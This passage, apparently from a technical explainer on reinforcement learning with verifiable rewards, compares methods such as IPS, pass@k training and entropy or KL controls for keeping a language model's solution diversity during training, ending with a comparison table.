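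Making probability proportional to reward is also a problem when there are many mediocre outcomes. With two outcomes worth 1 and a thousand worth 0.1, IPS's target policy would produce one of the two best outcomes in only 2 per cent of its responses.

### Rewarding success in several attempts

Another way to change the objective is to reward a group of attempts if any of them succeeds. Petrenko and colleagues cite *Pass@k Training* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) as a method that optimises pass@k instead of pass@1. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the gradient of pass@k equals the ordinary one multiplied by

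k(1 − p)^(k−1).

For k = 8, this factor is 3.8 when the model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time, 0.06 at 50 per cent and less than a millionth at 90 per cent. Training therefore concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves and almost stops on the rest. This addresses the overtraining that lowered pass@256 in long runs.

The pass@k objective does not favour a second solution to the same problem. For a single prompt, its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a positive number, which changes the speed of training but not its path. With exact gradients, the policy would have the same mixture of solutions A and B at 90 per cent accuracy as under ordinary training. The alternatives survive longer only because training slows down before the policy reaches that accuracy.

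A more direct approach gives extra reward to correct solutions to which the model assigns low probability. Petrenko and colleagues mention one such method that ranks the solutions in a batch by probability. It appears to be the method labelled "Unlikely" in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*. In that paper, the equation diversity of that method on school word problems was slightly higher than GRPO's but well below the base model's.

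### Distance, entropy or alternatives

| Method | Distance from the starting model | Entropy | Good alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic penalty, DPPO, DRPO | limited per step only | not controlled | not protected |
| Entropy-ratio clipping | not limited | limited per step only | not protected |
| Clip-Cov, KL-Cov | not limited over the run | falls more slowly | protected indirectly |
| REPO-R, ADAPO | not limited | steered towards its starting level | protected indirectly |
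| Rollback | reduced after an alarm | restored after an alarm | restored if the checkpoint had them |
| IPS | not limited | not controlled | protected if they count as different outcomes |
| Pass@k reward | not limited | not controlled | protects rarely solved problems, not second solutions |

A developer who mainly wants stable training can use any of the methods in the first four rows, none of which needs a reference model. Preserving particular alternatives is harder without one. An entropy controller keeps only a single number from the starting model, which cannot show whether the policy has replaced a good strategy with varied wording. IPS needs no record of the starting model because it aims for fixed shares, but it cannot reward an outcome that no longer appears in the samples. Conditional KL compares each correct response's probability with its original value, but this requires keeping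 the reference model.
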